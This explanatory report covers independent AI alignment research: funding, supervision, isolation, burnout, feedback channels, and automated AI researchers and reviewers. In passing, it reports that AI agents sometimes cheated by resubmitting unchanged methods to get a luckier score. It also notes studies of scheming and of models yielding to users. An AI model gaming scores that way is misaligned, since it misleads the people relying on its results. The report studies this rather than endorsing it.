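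Suppose another observer has a different summary, M, that also meets the mediation condition, so X and Y are independent given M. L can be worked out from X alone or from Y alone. Since X and Y are independent given M, they can always agree about L only if M already determines it. Anyone whose concepts fully explain the link between X and Y therefore has the information needed to recover L, however different those concepts are. In practice the conditions hold only approximately. But if people's concepts are natural latents, this is a reason to expect that a capable AI's internal model contains the information needed to reconstruct them.

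Finding those concepts is much harder. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth (2025) wrote that natural latents show which information matters, but not how to represent it or what laws connect the summaries. He called the question of how a trained network stores such structure "wide open". One reader, who admitted to not having followed the work in detail since the summer of 2024, thought the theory lumped together very different things, such as a particular tree and the concept of a tree, and was "probably basically useless". Six years after his first grant, Wentworth has a precise definition and some theorems, and is looking for the next step.

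### Who can work this way

Wentworth has become more pessimistic. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), he wrote that his hope that the field would form a useful paradigm was "basically dead", because most researchers had settled on easy problems.

Wentworth explained this with two imaginary newcomers on short grants or programmes. Alice works on getting a model to reveal what it knows, correctly realises that she is making no progress, and moves to another subject. Bob works on AI safety via debate, produces some small but tangible results, and gets more funding. Wentworth thinks Bob has done nothing to solve a central problem, but a funder can see Bob's results more easily than judge whether they matter. Researchers without a supervisor face the same problem, because they still need something to show when their grant runs out.

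He also raised his estimate of the skill required. In 2021 he thought the work probably called for graduate-level technical knowledge, and mentioned people who believed that less than an undergraduate degree could be enough. By 2024 he put the level at roughly that of a postdoctoral researcher in physics. He didn't mean the formal qualification, since he has only an undergraduate degree himself, but after trying to train people he had concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study. By that standard, many people on upskilling grants are years away from the work he thinks most needs doing.

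One reviewer thought that much of what he dismissed as easy was sensible prioritisation of problems people can make progress on, and that he was wrong about the technical background of MATS fellows. Another found his diagnosis useful but thought researchers with well-developed taste could do great work by following their curiosity, without trying to solve the whole problem at once.

People who don't know whether they are suited to unsupervised research can try it for a few months. Wentworth told one reader with three years of savings that eight weeks was too short and suggested twelve to sixteen. He also advised writing up the reasoning as well as the results. A 50-year-old independent researcher proposed a quicker test: skim several research agendas and ask which looks most promising and which you could contribute to. If they all look the same, you probably shouldn't be directing your own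 work.

### The argument for supervision

In the months after FTX collapsed, a researcher at FAR AI accepted that a few people, including Wentworth, do well alone, but was sceptical about most others. The researcher knew of no other field that leaves junior people to work without structure or supervision. Research is difficult to learn without experienced people around, so someone who spends years alone may never become a senior researcher who can lead others. The researcher therefore wanted more jobs in organisations.

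Independent work is also a risky career move. Someone who spends two years on their own without producing papers or code has very little to put on a CV, while someone who finishes a mediocre doctorate at least has the title.

These objections are strong against paying beginners to work alone, but much weaker against Wentworth's later position, because someone with the skills of a physics postdoc has usually already had a supervisor for years.

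In reply to the FAR AI researcher's comment, one person pointed to Einstein, who published his famous 1905 papers while working at the Swiss patent office. Einstein had no supervisor for his physics there, but he was not isolated. In his paper on special relativity, he thanked his friend Michele Besso for help. A reader of *The Field of AI Alignment* noted that Einstein sent more than 14,500 letters in his lifetime, though it isn't clear how many were technical, and that the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had a role in general relativity. Einstein also had a physics degree and could test his ideas against his field's well-established theories. His example shows that a trained person can do great work outside a university, but it gives little support for leaving untrained people alone in a field with no agreed methods.

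Another reply was that a grant for independent work is easier to get than a place on a doctoral programme, since many programmes accept fewer than 10% of applicants and may also require teaching. That was true of the LTFF in 2022 and early 2023. But a doctorate provides income for much longer. If a programme accepts 10% of applicants and pays them for five years, one application is worth six months of funding on average. At the LTFF's acceptance rate of 37.4%, an application for a six-month grant was worth a little over two months, although the applicant could try again sooner. The case for grants looks weaker now that the LTFF has closed, and how easy a grant is to get is not evidence of how much people learn while they have it.

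The same person worried that without independent funding, more people would join AI companies, whose growing money and prestige might affect their judgement. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, gave this some support when he told Transformer that he had been fairly well insulated from commercial pressure there, but that staying insulated now is probably a different matter. However, Daniel Tan, writing on LessWrong in May 2026, suspected that the companies have a store of alignment research they can never publish because it would reveal how they train their models. If so, an independent researcher may spend months rediscovering some of it. A university or a nonprofit can also keep a researcher out of the companies while providing a supervisor, so this reply supports work outside industry in general, supervised or not.

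### Evidence from inventors

The person who brought up Einstein also argued more generally that most independent researchers will produce nothing useful, but that this is common in academic work too, and a few people who found a new paradigm could make up for the rest. This hits-based reasoning works best if working alone produces more extreme results, both good and bad.

Research on patents gives some reason to doubt that working alone leads to more breakthroughs. In *Lone Inventors as Sources of Breakthroughs*, Singh and Fleming (2010) criticised earlier work for assuming that anything that raises the chance of a breakthrough also raises the chance of failure. They proposed that teams have fewer very poor outcomes because they select ideas more rigorously, and more great successes because they can combine more knowledge. If this holds for alignment, a funder who backs people working alone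 accepts more failures without getting more breakthroughs.

The size of the difference is less certain. Inoue and Liu (2013), in *Revealing the intricate effect of collaboration on innovation*, studied several decades of Japanese and American patents and found that teams of inventors did only slightly better than individuals. Excessive collaboration with the same people brought no significant benefit.

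*Revisiting the Role of Collaboration in Creating Breakthrough Inventions* (Chan, Mihm and Sosa, 2021) compared lone inventors with teams using American patents from 1985 to 2009. Lone inventors were less likely to achieve a breakthrough in utility patents, which protect how something works, but not in design patents, which protect how something looks. Chan and colleagues suggested this was because a design is hard to split into separate pieces, so a team spends more effort on coordination. Lone inventors' disadvantage in utility patents was also smaller when the invention was hard to split up, and those who had collaborated in the past could even outperform teams on such inventions.

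Finding a new framing for alignment seems hard to divide among researchers, which gives some support to Wentworth's view. That support is stronger for someone who has worked closely with others before and now works alone than for a recent graduate on a first grant.

All this evidence is indirect. Patents come mostly from fields with established methods, and these studies compare lone inventors with teams, not unsupervised researchers with supervised ones. An inventor listed alone on a patent may well have had a manager.

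### What automated researchers change

Work that is easy to split up and measure is also the kind that AI agents now do well. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, a problem that resembles people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than the weak one, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents working in parallel reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000.

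In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) reported a broader test in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Agents tried to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery of users, in small open models. For each failure, five agents proposed training methods, ran them and read each other's results. For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human method on all seven, taking 6.4 hours on average.

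The comparison gives the agents an advantage. The people submitted a single idea and could not revise it, while the agents' score is inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues treat the comparison as evidence that people and agents should divide the work, with people choosing or building the tests and refining what the agents find.

It is less clear whether agents need direction from people. Chen and colleagues gave agents a human idea to start from in 30 runs and let them choose their own direction in another 30, and the two sets did about equally well. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, agents assigned different directions did much better than agents left to themselves, which soon converged on a few approaches.

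Joseph Bloom's six-month grant of $50,000 comes to about $48 an hour for a 40-hour week. Wen and colleagues' agents cost about $22 an hour, including computing. Chen and colleagues estimate that theirs cost roughly $4 an hour, excluding the computers used for training. A funder who wants a better score on an existing test now has little reason to pay a newcomer to work on it for six months.

Solo researchers can use agents too. In the discussion of the FAR AI researcher's comment, one alignment researcher complained of having to write all the routine code alone and having nobody to point out mistakes. Agents can do much of the coding, but checking is harder to delegate because they sometimes cheat. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly resubmissions of an unchanged method to try for a better score by chance.

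The results are also weak evidence about whether a solution will work elsewhere. When Wen and colleagues applied one of their agents' best ideas to a model in Anthropic's own training system, the improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that existing tests can measure, and point out that agents have nothing to optimize when a failure is new or rare and nobody has written a test for it. An independent researcher could write one, but this opportunity may not last. *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using automated experimenters to improve evaluation methods too.

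The case for independence may be stronger than it was for work without a clear test. Wen and colleagues hope that giving measurable problems to AI agents will free people for vaguer, riskier ones that need more judgement. Wentworth expects human understanding to remain the main limit even when AI does some of the work, because someone has to tell real progress from plausible rubbish. He wrote that before either of these experiments, and neither tested open-ended research, so they don't settle whether he is right.

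*Dan Braun's Shortform* encourages new researchers to take on narrow projects, as long as they know why they are doing them. AI agents can now do many such projects faster and more cheaply. A newcomer can still learn a lot by doing one, but the funder is then paying for the learning and should judge the grant as an upskilling grant.

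## What happens to the work when a researcher is alone?

Even when a grant pays mainly for learning, the recipient has to decide each day what to work on and whether they have done enough. In 2023 the LTFF paid someone for two months to find out what this is like and whether they were suited to it. The researcher also wanted to know which areas of alignment looked most promising and whether they could contribute.

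They took one subfield at a time, worked on an open problem in it for a week or two, and tracked how hopeful they felt and how much progress they were making. At that pace, they could cover four to eight problems in two months. They spent the first month at home and the second at a desk in the local effective altruism office.

One independent researcher found that writing code and running experiments took less time than expected, while deciding what to do next and writing up the results took much longer. AI agents can now do much of the coding, which has probably widened this gap. The researcher wished they had spent less time at the computer and more with pen and paper. Getting started was also easier than expected, and the researcher thought a few weeks were often enough for significant progress on an open problem, though nobody else assessed the work.

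The researcher found it hard to know when to switch direction, whether to finish an old project before starting a new one, and how to divide the day between learning, thinking, experimenting and writing. They also struggled with procrastination. Having a desk in an office made a big difference in the second month, because colleagues made them take breaks and gave them someone to talk to when they were stuck. But by then the researcher also had a month's practice, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the office.

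After the first month, the researcher wanted to continue and applied to Lightspeed Grants, which turned them down. Lightspeed could fund only a small part of what applicants requested, so the refusal is weak evidence about how the trial went. The refusal left the researcher without an income, so they signed up with a food delivery service to cover the rent and planned to enter a contest with prize money for finding hidden behaviours in neural networks. Because replies take about a month, anyone on a two-month grant has to apply for the next one about halfway through, with a month's work to show.

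Despite all this, the researcher called independent research "fantastic" and urged others to try it for two months.

### Work with no stopping point

The trial's schedule set when the researcher would drop each problem. Someone else, whose full-time contract on a MIRI project ended one September, had no such schedule and got stuck. MIRI traditionally held that its own research was going badly but that nobody else's had any chance of making AI safe. After a year there, the contractor agreed that MIRI's research was going badly and wanted to find out whether anyone else's had a chance. The contractor planned to read, think, write down the results and talk to lots of people.

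The contractor foresaw that this could go on indefinitely and set a hard deadline at the end of the month to stop and re-evaluate. They still didn't know what to do next when it arrived. They believed a little more thinking would settle it and did not set another deadline.

Over the next two months, the contractor gradually stopped getting work done. They stopped wanting to talk to people because they were embarrassed by how little progress they had made, and they began to dread sitting down at their desk. Several times they resolved to give up on the question and just make a decision, but they didn't know what to decide.

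They got unstuck by lowering their ambitions. They couldn't work out which skills their future research would need, so they decided to learn whatever somebody was offering to teach. They applied widely and in January joined ARENA, a London course that teaches machine learning engineering to people going into AI safety. They worked more than ten hours a day there and enjoyed it. While explaining half-formed ideas to others on the course, they came up with a research idea, which they turned into an experiment over a weekend of coding with a researcher from the same building.

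The contractor had stayed stuck because nobody was waiting for the result and nothing in the question showed when it had been answered. The contractor believed that people shouldn't reject an important view until they can state it well enough to satisfy those who hold it. They later noticed that this rule needs a limit on effort, because without one a person can only accept the view or investigate it forever. Past that limit, it is acceptable to decide that the view is nonsense or badly explained and do something else.

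Another week on a question always seems worthwhile to a researcher who judges each week as if it were the first. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that the question has an answer they can find, and that if it does, they have a 50% chance of finding it in any given week. Their chance of success in the first week is 25%. After four weeks without an answer, the chance that there is one to find has fallen to about 6%, and the chance of finding it in the fifth week to about 3%. A supervisor who asks about progress every week would probably notice this decline.

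Marius Hobbhahn, who had done independent research alongside his doctorate for about a year, suggested a test for whether to continue a project in *Some advice on independent research* (2022). He asked himself how likely further exploration was to change his final decision about it. Often he knew early on that a project wouldn't be worth it even if it succeeded, and dropped it.

Hobbhahn guessed how a solo project usually goes. He based this on talking to many people and didn't count cases. The researcher gets a grant, makes some progress, runs into obstacles and cuts the project down. It is still too ambitious, so they cut it again to a small part of the original question. When the money is about to run out, they write up what they have. Readers are encouraging, but the researcher is dissatisfied and moves on to something else.

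In his story, the end of the grant works as a deadline, and the researcher does at least publish something. But the date depends on the money, not the state of the project, and it falls just when the researcher has to look for more funding.

Hobbhahn recommended writing a plan of two or three pages before starting, setting intermediate goals, and planning from the start to publish a post that answers the research question, even if the answer is that nothing worked. This seems right for most people on a first grant, but researchers who must publish every few months will tend to choose questions they can finish, which Wentworth complained about in the field as a whole. A limit of two weeks per problem would have ended his own work on natural abstraction almost at once.

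Aiming too high can be just as discouraging. One reader of Hobbhahn's advice tried to do something entirely original as soon as they started taking alignment seriously. They learned a lot from getting it wrong, but were so disheartened that they put off doing more for a long time. The reader thought newcomers should expect to spend a while building skills first.

Outside deadlines don't solve everything either. After ARENA, the former MIRI contractor led four junior researchers on a three-month project through SPAR, a part-time mentoring programme that expects a finished result. The team still avoided questions that might have forced them to abandon much of the work, and found it easy to spend weeks adjusting the same code. The deadline also made them reluctant to change direction, because they wanted everyone's work to appear in the final write-up. Their second SPAR project went much better.

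### What colleagues add

In *As an independent researcher, how do you stay or become motivated*, a 2022 EA Forum question, a researcher at a nonprofit said it helped them to have a manager, weekly check-ins, milestones agreed with others, daily updates and colleagues who read early drafts. They wondered how people managed without these things. But they also said they often had trouble focusing on their most important tasks even with all this support, so being alone doesn't explain every unproductive week.

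In answer to the question *As an independent researcher, what are the biggest bottlenecks*, David Manheim said that longer-term funding was a problem but that "the biggest thing is working alone". When he worked independently, he built collaborations to stay motivated.

Colleagues also influence what people choose to work on. Daniel Eth, who assessed grants for the LTFF, wrote that the largest risk for long-term independent researchers was that their work would lose touch with the field's concerns and become almost worthless (quoted in *Independent research*). A colleague would probably point this out to an employee long before a year had passed. People working alone also have trouble getting criticism of the work itself, and a researcher who has drifted this far may not know whom to ask.

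### Evidence from remote teams

No controlled study compares alignment researchers who work alone with those who work among others. The closest large body of evidence is about scientists who work with distant co-authors. In *Remote Collaboration Fuses Fewer Breakthrough Ideas*, Lin, Frey and Wu (2022) analysed about 20 million papers from 1960 to 2020 and 4 million patents from 1976 to 2020. They called a team "onsite" if all its members were in the same city and "remote" otherwise.

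To identify breakthroughs, they used a score for how far a paper displaced the work it built on. It depends on three counts of later papers:

- *a*, the number that cite the paper but none of its references;
- *b*, the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references;
- *c*, the number that cite only its references.

The score is (*a* − *b*) / (*a* + *b* + *c*), which lies between −1 and 1. If 60 later papers cite only the new paper (*a*), 20 cite both it and its references (*b*), and 20 cite only its references (*c*), the score is 0.4. A positive score means later researchers mostly treat the paper as a new starting point. Watson and Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA scores 0.96, while the 2001 paper on the human genome scores slightly below zero.

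For teams in a single city, 28% of papers had a positive score, compared with 22% for teams more than 600 kilometres apart. For patents, the figures were 67% and 55%. Some of this gap arises because remote teams also differ in their size, their fields and how well their members know one another. When Lin and colleagues controlled for these factors and compared the same scientists in both kinds of team, the gap was much smaller, at 20.4% onsite against 19.5% remote for papers and 58.2% against 56.5% for patents.

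The difference in what people did was larger. The comparison covered the roles of 21,373 scientists who had worked in both kinds of team, based on statements of who did what from 89,575 papers in four journals.

| Share of scientists contributing to | Onsite | Remote |
|---|---|---|
| Conceiving the research | 63% | 51% |
| Writing the paper | 60% | 49% |
| Analysing data | 58% | 50% |
| Performing experiments | 42% | 43% |

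Distance also mattered more between senior and junior researchers. In remote teams, the chance that two co-authors conceived the research together was 33% if they had similar citation counts, but 23% if one had ten thousand times as many citations as the other. In onsite teams, it stayed at about 34% regardless of the difference in citations. Lin and colleagues suggest that people need to be together to develop early ideas because these are hard to put into words, while they can divide up experiments and analysis by email.

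This explanation fits both accounts above. The person on the two-month trial got through experiments quickly but was slow to decide what to do next, and the former MIRI contractor found a research idea by explaining unfinished thoughts to people in the same room. But two anecdotes can't confirm the explanation, and the study applies only partly to people working alone, for several reasons.

The study's most important limitation is that it left out every paper with a single author. Its remote scientists still had a team, and usually an employer and colleagues in the same building. The loss could be greater for someone with none of these. On the other hand, Lin and colleagues cite earlier research showing that small teams and solo researchers are more likely than large teams to produce disruptive work, so being alone may have advantages that a study of teams can't detect. The "onsite" label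 is also loose, since it would include two people who live in the same city but never meet in person.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli disputed the score itself in a 2025 re-analysis, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. As reference lists get longer, later papers become more likely to share a reference with any given paper, which lowers that paper's score. This matters most for comparisons between decades, and less here because Lin and colleagues controlled for period.

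Newer evidence from the pandemic is weaker. Venturini, Sikdar and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Remote Working on Scientific Collaboration and Impact*, studied 1.6 million preprints. After 2020, co-authors were farther apart and more often at different institutions, and papers on subjects other than Covid received fewer citations in their first year. Venturini and colleagues suggest that losing face-to-face contact lowered the quality of research. But the two trends may be unrelated, and Lin and colleagues found that papers by more distant teams received more citations over five years.

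Together, these studies give some reason to think that lone researchers most need other people when choosing a problem and working out an approach. They don't estimate how much a researcher loses by working alone at those stages.

### Guilt, burnout and high stakes

The researcher on the two-month trial had to decide whether it was all right to take time off, and warned that people may feel guilty when they do. They may also feel that they are wasting donated money. An employee who has a bad week still has a contract and fixed leave, but a grantee has to judge whether resting is fair to the donors and the cause.

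The trial's author also found the job hard to explain to friends and family. *The independent researcher*, an essay about independent research in general, describes a similar awkwardness, since living on savings sounds worse than having a big institutional grant. Researchers without a university or a well-known funder behind them struggle to convince people that they are any good. The essay's author thinks they need this recognition to stay sane, because they are studying something nobody else studies and don't know how it will turn out.

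The best figures on mental strain come from a 2026 survey by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes psychological tools. Its founder, Spencer Greenberg, presented the results in an interview, *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026). Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. Of these, 68% had trouble switching off from work, 60% felt like impostors, 59% had experienced some burnout, and 56% felt guilt. Just over half said their difficulties had at least a moderate effect on their productivity, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving. Few seemed to have a clinical anxiety disorder or major depression.

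These numbers don't measure how common burnout is among independent alignment researchers. The survey covered people working on AI safety, animal welfare, global health and other causes, and Greenberg gave no separate results for the self-employed. Participation was voluntary, and Clearer Thinking advertised the survey as being about psychological challenges, which probably attracted people who had them. Even a random sample of 80 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points.

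In another small survey, of people in Australia and New Zealand who worked in AI safety or hoped to, 26 of 36 respondents (72%) had felt lonely or disconnected at least sometimes. In the Clearer Thinking survey, 32% reported loneliness or isolation. The wording may explain some of the difference, because the Australian and New Zealand survey asked how often people felt lonely, while the Clearer Thinking survey asked them to choose problems from a list. Distance from the main research centres may also matter, as it did for Richard Möhn in Kagoshima. More than half of the Australian and New Zealand respondents did not yet have a job in the field.

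People in the field disagree about the cause of the strain. *Burnout, depression, and AI safety* blames a lack of hope more than overwork. Its author has seen people become miserable when they expect the work to fail and expect to die if it does. It advises estimating honestly whether the work is likely to help, and stopping if it isn't. A programme manager in the field thought instead that people who believe they are reducing the risk of human extinction always have a reason to keep working, so they burn out even without especially long hours.

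Greenberg pointed out that a common technique in cognitive behavioural therapy, asking anxious patients to weigh the evidence for and against a fear, is poorly suited to worries about AI risk. This often shrinks the fear, but people who work on AI risk have usually done it already and concluded that the danger is real. He recommended thinking about rest as an athlete would, since athletes who push themselves to the limit every day get injured.

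Much of the strain may instead be ordinary. One person compared the survey with studies of early-career academics, in which 51% had considered leaving because work was harming their mental health. The comparison is rough because the questions differ and an AI model found the academic studies. A critic replied that AI safety is much better funded than academia and lacks its insecure jobs. But funding for the field doesn't make each person's income secure, and many people move between short fellowships and grants. For someone with a six-month grant and no employer, insecurity seems at least as likely to cause strain as fear of extinction. Funders could reduce that insecurity by making longer grants, whatever they think about the other explanations.

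Being around other researchers can also make it harder to stop thinking about work. In the summer of 2026, members of a residency in the San Francisco Bay Area discussed AI safety with colleagues over lunch, with housemates in the evening and with friends at weekends. One of them arrived planning a major life change to work in the field, burned out quickly and moved back towards a more conventional career.

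## Where does an unsupervised researcher get feedback?

Colleagues notice each other's mistakes, and a doctoral supervisor has a duty to notice the student's. The supervisor also steers the student towards a problem worth solving, decides when a result is good enough to publish, tells the student to drop a failing project, and vouches for them when they apply for jobs or money. Researchers on small grants without a supervisor have to find a separate substitute for each of these jobs.

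Independent researchers can read other people's research agendas and hear what a fund manager thinks of their plan when choosing a problem. Commenters, reviewers and AI models can catch errors. Conferences and journals set a standard for a finished result. Hardly anyone tells an independent researcher to stop, except a funder who declines to renew a grant. Writing publicly can help researchers find people who will vouch for them, but Wentworth warned in *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency* that this takes a long time, especially outside the San Francisco Bay Area.

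One researcher in London spent nine months building skills and a few more working independently, and found it hard to improve without comments from more experienced people. Their ideas developed slowly, and they struggled to know whether to stick with one or try another. Getting any feedback took a lot of initiative.

### Comments on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

Posting on LessWrong is free, and the discussion can be quick and detailed, which Transformer describes as rare in traditional venues. But many posts get no serious response. Wentworth wrote that experienced researchers ignore most posts they find unpromising, partly because explaining what is wrong takes a lot of work and partly because there is too much to read.

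A post may get no useful comments because it is wrong, unclear, on an unpopular subject or unread. Suppose 90% of weak posts and 70% of good ones get no useful comments, and an author initially thinks their post is equally likely to be weak or good. If it gets none, the author should raise their estimate that it is weak only from 50% to 56%.

Wentworth thought that experienced researchers were much more likely to give their opinion if an author messaged them to ask for it. For ideas that aren't ready for a full write-up, *No, you need to write clearer*, a post for people in alignment, recommends a chat server, a short informal post on LessWrong or a trusted friend. The author can then get criticism before spending days polishing a post.

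Popular posts may not get a careful check either. The Alignment Journal, a peer-reviewed venue that began inviting papers in 2026, calls feedback on informally published safety research "extremely uneven" and says that all but the most popular work often lacks deep expert review. In a discussion about adding formal reviews to the Alignment Forum, one researcher doubted that they would be much good, because commenters rarely engaged with the details of a post and most seemed to know too little machine learning to judge experiments in detail.

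The forum also favours some problems and styles. A 50-year-old independent researcher told newcomers that they could see it as a big tent for every new idea, or as a meeting place for people who prefer particular problems and ways of working. The researcher warned that good ideas might attract little interest there and advised newcomers not to tie their self-worth to the forum. Another researcher, who wrote a series on value learning (the attempt to have AI systems learn what people want), found that posts written to persuade readers who held a view common on the forum got more upvotes than posts that set out the researcher's own view.

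Praise from like-minded readers can mislead too. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who worry that studies of "scheming", in which AI systems secretly pursue their own aims, could repeat the mistakes of ape-language research fifty years ago. Most of these studies come from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expect powerful AI soon and may read too much into ambiguous behaviour. Specialists in natural language processing also complain that newcomers to interpretability keep rediscovering existing methods because they ignore mainstream venues. Someone who posts only on LessWrong could spend months on a technique that such a specialist would recognise at once.

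### Conferences and journals

Conferences provide reviewers from outside the community, but the process is slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months. The reviewers are unpaid, and some hand the work to ChatGPT, a practice that ICML, a major machine learning conference, has condemned.

The decision also depends partly on luck. In 2014 and 2021, another major conference, NeurIPS, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*). Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. One rejection is therefore weak evidence that work falls below the field's standard. The written comments may be more useful, but this varies. One physicist with a few published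 papers said the only useful comment from reviewers pointed out a typo.

Unaffiliated authors face some extra obstacles when submitting papers. Many conferences take submissions through OpenReview, where a new account without an institutional email address can wait up to two weeks for approval, according to Algorithmic Learning Theory's *Submission instructions*, so someone who registers a week before the deadline may miss it. Since January 2026, arXiv, the main server for machine learning preprints, has required first-time authors to get an endorsement from an established author in their field, whereas a university email address used to be enough. People working alone also have no co-author to check their references, and CERN Courier (2026) reported that arXiv may suspend authors for a year if they submit unchecked AI output such as invented references.

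The Alignment Journal aims to be faster and better suited to alignment research. It plans to give reviewers a nominal four weeks, pay them, and charge authors nothing. Under one tentative scheme, a reviewer would earn $600 for completing a standard review of a 20-page paper within three weeks. One of its senior editors is Vanessa Kosoy, whose work on her learning-theoretic agenda the LTFF once helped fund. The journal started with invited papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026.

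The Alignment Journal's published criteria give lone researchers a standard to check a draft against before anyone else reads it. Under these criteria, a paper should be correct, improve understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. Its central claim should still matter if the reader forgets the particular model, dataset or benchmark. Negative results are welcome, including refutations of published work.

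These rules suit theorists better than experimenters. The editors normally decline, without review, a paper that reports what its author found inside a model but makes no formal claim about what such findings can establish. Much of newcomers' work on small grants is of this kind. Authors must also post a preprint first, so a newcomer with a machine learning paper usually needs an endorsement before any reviewer sees it.

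For each accepted paper, a reviewer will write a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses, and the reviewers can sign it. For an author without a supervisor, this is close to a reference letter.

### Mentors, funders and coaches

A remote mentor can give quick feedback for free. Adam Shimi, who spoke to Evan Hubinger for about an hour a week, never had to wait long to ask a question. Finding a mentor is the hard part. Alex Altair told Transformer that he finds it much easier to deal with people he already knows, because he has to vet strangers first. Organised programmes avoid this problem by matching newcomers with mentors.

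Applying to the LTFF took a day's work and about a month's wait. For many independent researchers, it was a rare chance to have an experienced person assess their whole plan. A rejection can be very useful if it comes with reasons, as Steven Byrnes's did. Without reasons, it is hard to interpret, because a fund may reject a plan its managers like, as the LTFF could when it was short of money in 2023. Asking for the reasons is worthwhile, since the answer may show whether to change the plan or just apply elsewhere.

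Several refusals are stronger evidence against a plan than one refusal, but only if the funders judged it separately. Five refusals on Lightcone Commons, where funders can follow the same evaluators, may reflect one evaluator's doubts.

Coaches mainly help with habits and deadlines. In early 2023 AI Safety Support, which advised people entering the field, had a policy of turning nobody away, while 80,000 Hours could not see everyone who applied. A paid coach offers regular appointments. At an assumed $150 an hour, a weekly one-hour call throughout a six-month grant costs $3,900, or 13% of a $30,000 stipend. A coach who doesn't know the field can't tell whether an experiment is sound, but can ask every week whether the researcher met the last goal and hold them to a date for giving up.

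### AI models as critics

AI models are the cheapest and fastest critics available, but there are few detailed accounts of how independent alignment researchers use them. The closest is *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026), about a test of AI reviewers that Paul Litvak worked on without co-authors. Litvak used Anthropic's model Claude to suggest approaches, do background research, write code and evaluate results. Claude came up with the basic design, but an AI agent also tried to score the results with methods that were too simple, and fixing this took several attempts. Litvak spot-checked the material instead of reading all of it, and admits feeling somewhat uneasy about that.

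He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and counted how many each system caught. The best model caught 71 and the worst system, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times added nothing, so a researcher gains more by asking models from different companies. Most of the models cost 10 to 40 cents a paper. Refine.ink, a specialised service, cost about $50 and caught 57 errors, including some that the other systems missed.

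In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) got similar results with papers from eight subject areas. Their best system caught 71.6% of planted errors, and six models together caught 83.3%.

How many errors an AI reviewer catches depends heavily on the model and how the researcher uses it. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints on astrophysics and machine learning. Given the same instructions, the best and worst of three leading models had detection rates about 50 percentage points apart. On the astrophysics papers, the researchers also compared a one-sentence request for a referee's report with 978 lines of instructions. The longer instructions raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's detection rate from 12% to 37% and Claude Opus 4.7's from 37% to 53%, but GPT-5.5 stayed at about 61%. Claude caught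 79% of numerical errors when it could only read the paper, and 91% when it could also write and run code. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so detection rates are probably higher now.

Those figures come from planted errors, which may not resemble the ones researchers make. Kim and colleagues instead asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms from reviews of 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals, some by human reviewers and some by AI models. The scientists judged 92% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, compared with 82% to 86% for the three models. But the models' correct criticisms were more often significant. For the best model, 60% of criticisms were correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewers.

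About one in six of the models' criticisms was therefore wrong, and a beginner may not be able to tell which. Many of the wrong ones came from ignorance of a subfield's methods or from treating minor issues as serious. Two models also made the same criticism about 21% of the time, compared with about 3% for two people. The overlap between models may be this high because Kim and colleagues allowed each model at most five criticisms per paper, and the models probably chose the most conspicuous problems first. That could reconcile it with the finding that different models catch different planted errors.

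These systems are particularly weak at catching omissions. All seven errors that every system in Litvak's test missed were pieces of information he had removed from the papers. One was a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, which a careful reader would have asked about.

Models are also weaker at judging whether work matters. For its 2026 conference, AAAI produced an AI review of all 22,977 papers in the main review round, in less than a day and for under $1 each. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that people who answered a voluntary survey rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, including spotting technical errors. The most common complaint in written comments was poor judgement of novelty and significance. In a separate test with planted errors, the system caught 76% of those affecting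 correctness but 45% of those affecting significance.

Researchers working alone may also argue a model out of a valid criticism, since nobody else is there to defend the criticism. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) tested how models respond when users dispute their answers. When models could not finish their reasoning, reducing how often they gave in to users also reduced how often they corrected real mistakes. With room to reason, models corrected themselves more than they gave in. It is therefore better to let the model answer an objection at length than to demand a quick yes or no.

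### One mistake, followed through each channel

Suppose a researcher on a six-month grant wants to know whether a language model's internal activity reveals when it is lying. They write 200 questions in five wordings each, for 1,000 prompts in all. They record whether the model lies on each prompt, train a simple classifier on the internal activity for 800 randomly chosen prompts, and test it on the other 200. The classifier is right 94% of the time.

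The mistake is in the random split. The model usually lies on all five versions of a question or on none, so the classifier can learn to recognise the question instead of the lie. It has already seen another version of nearly every test question in training, because the probability that a test prompt's four other versions are all in the test set too is about 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If the researcher kept all five versions of each question on the same side of the split, accuracy might fall to 60%.

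The experiment ends in week 3 and the researcher posts a write-up in week 5. The write-up describes a random split of 1,000 prompts but doesn't mention the rewording, because the researcher doesn't realise it matters. The weeks below are rough estimates.

| Channel | Cost to the researcher | When the mistake comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor (for comparison) | None | Week 3 or 4, at the next meeting |
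| AI model with the code and data | Probably a few dollars at most | Week 3, the same day |
| AI model with only the write-up | About 30 cents | Week 5, but probably never |
| Friend or chat server | None | Week 4, if someone asks about the prompts |
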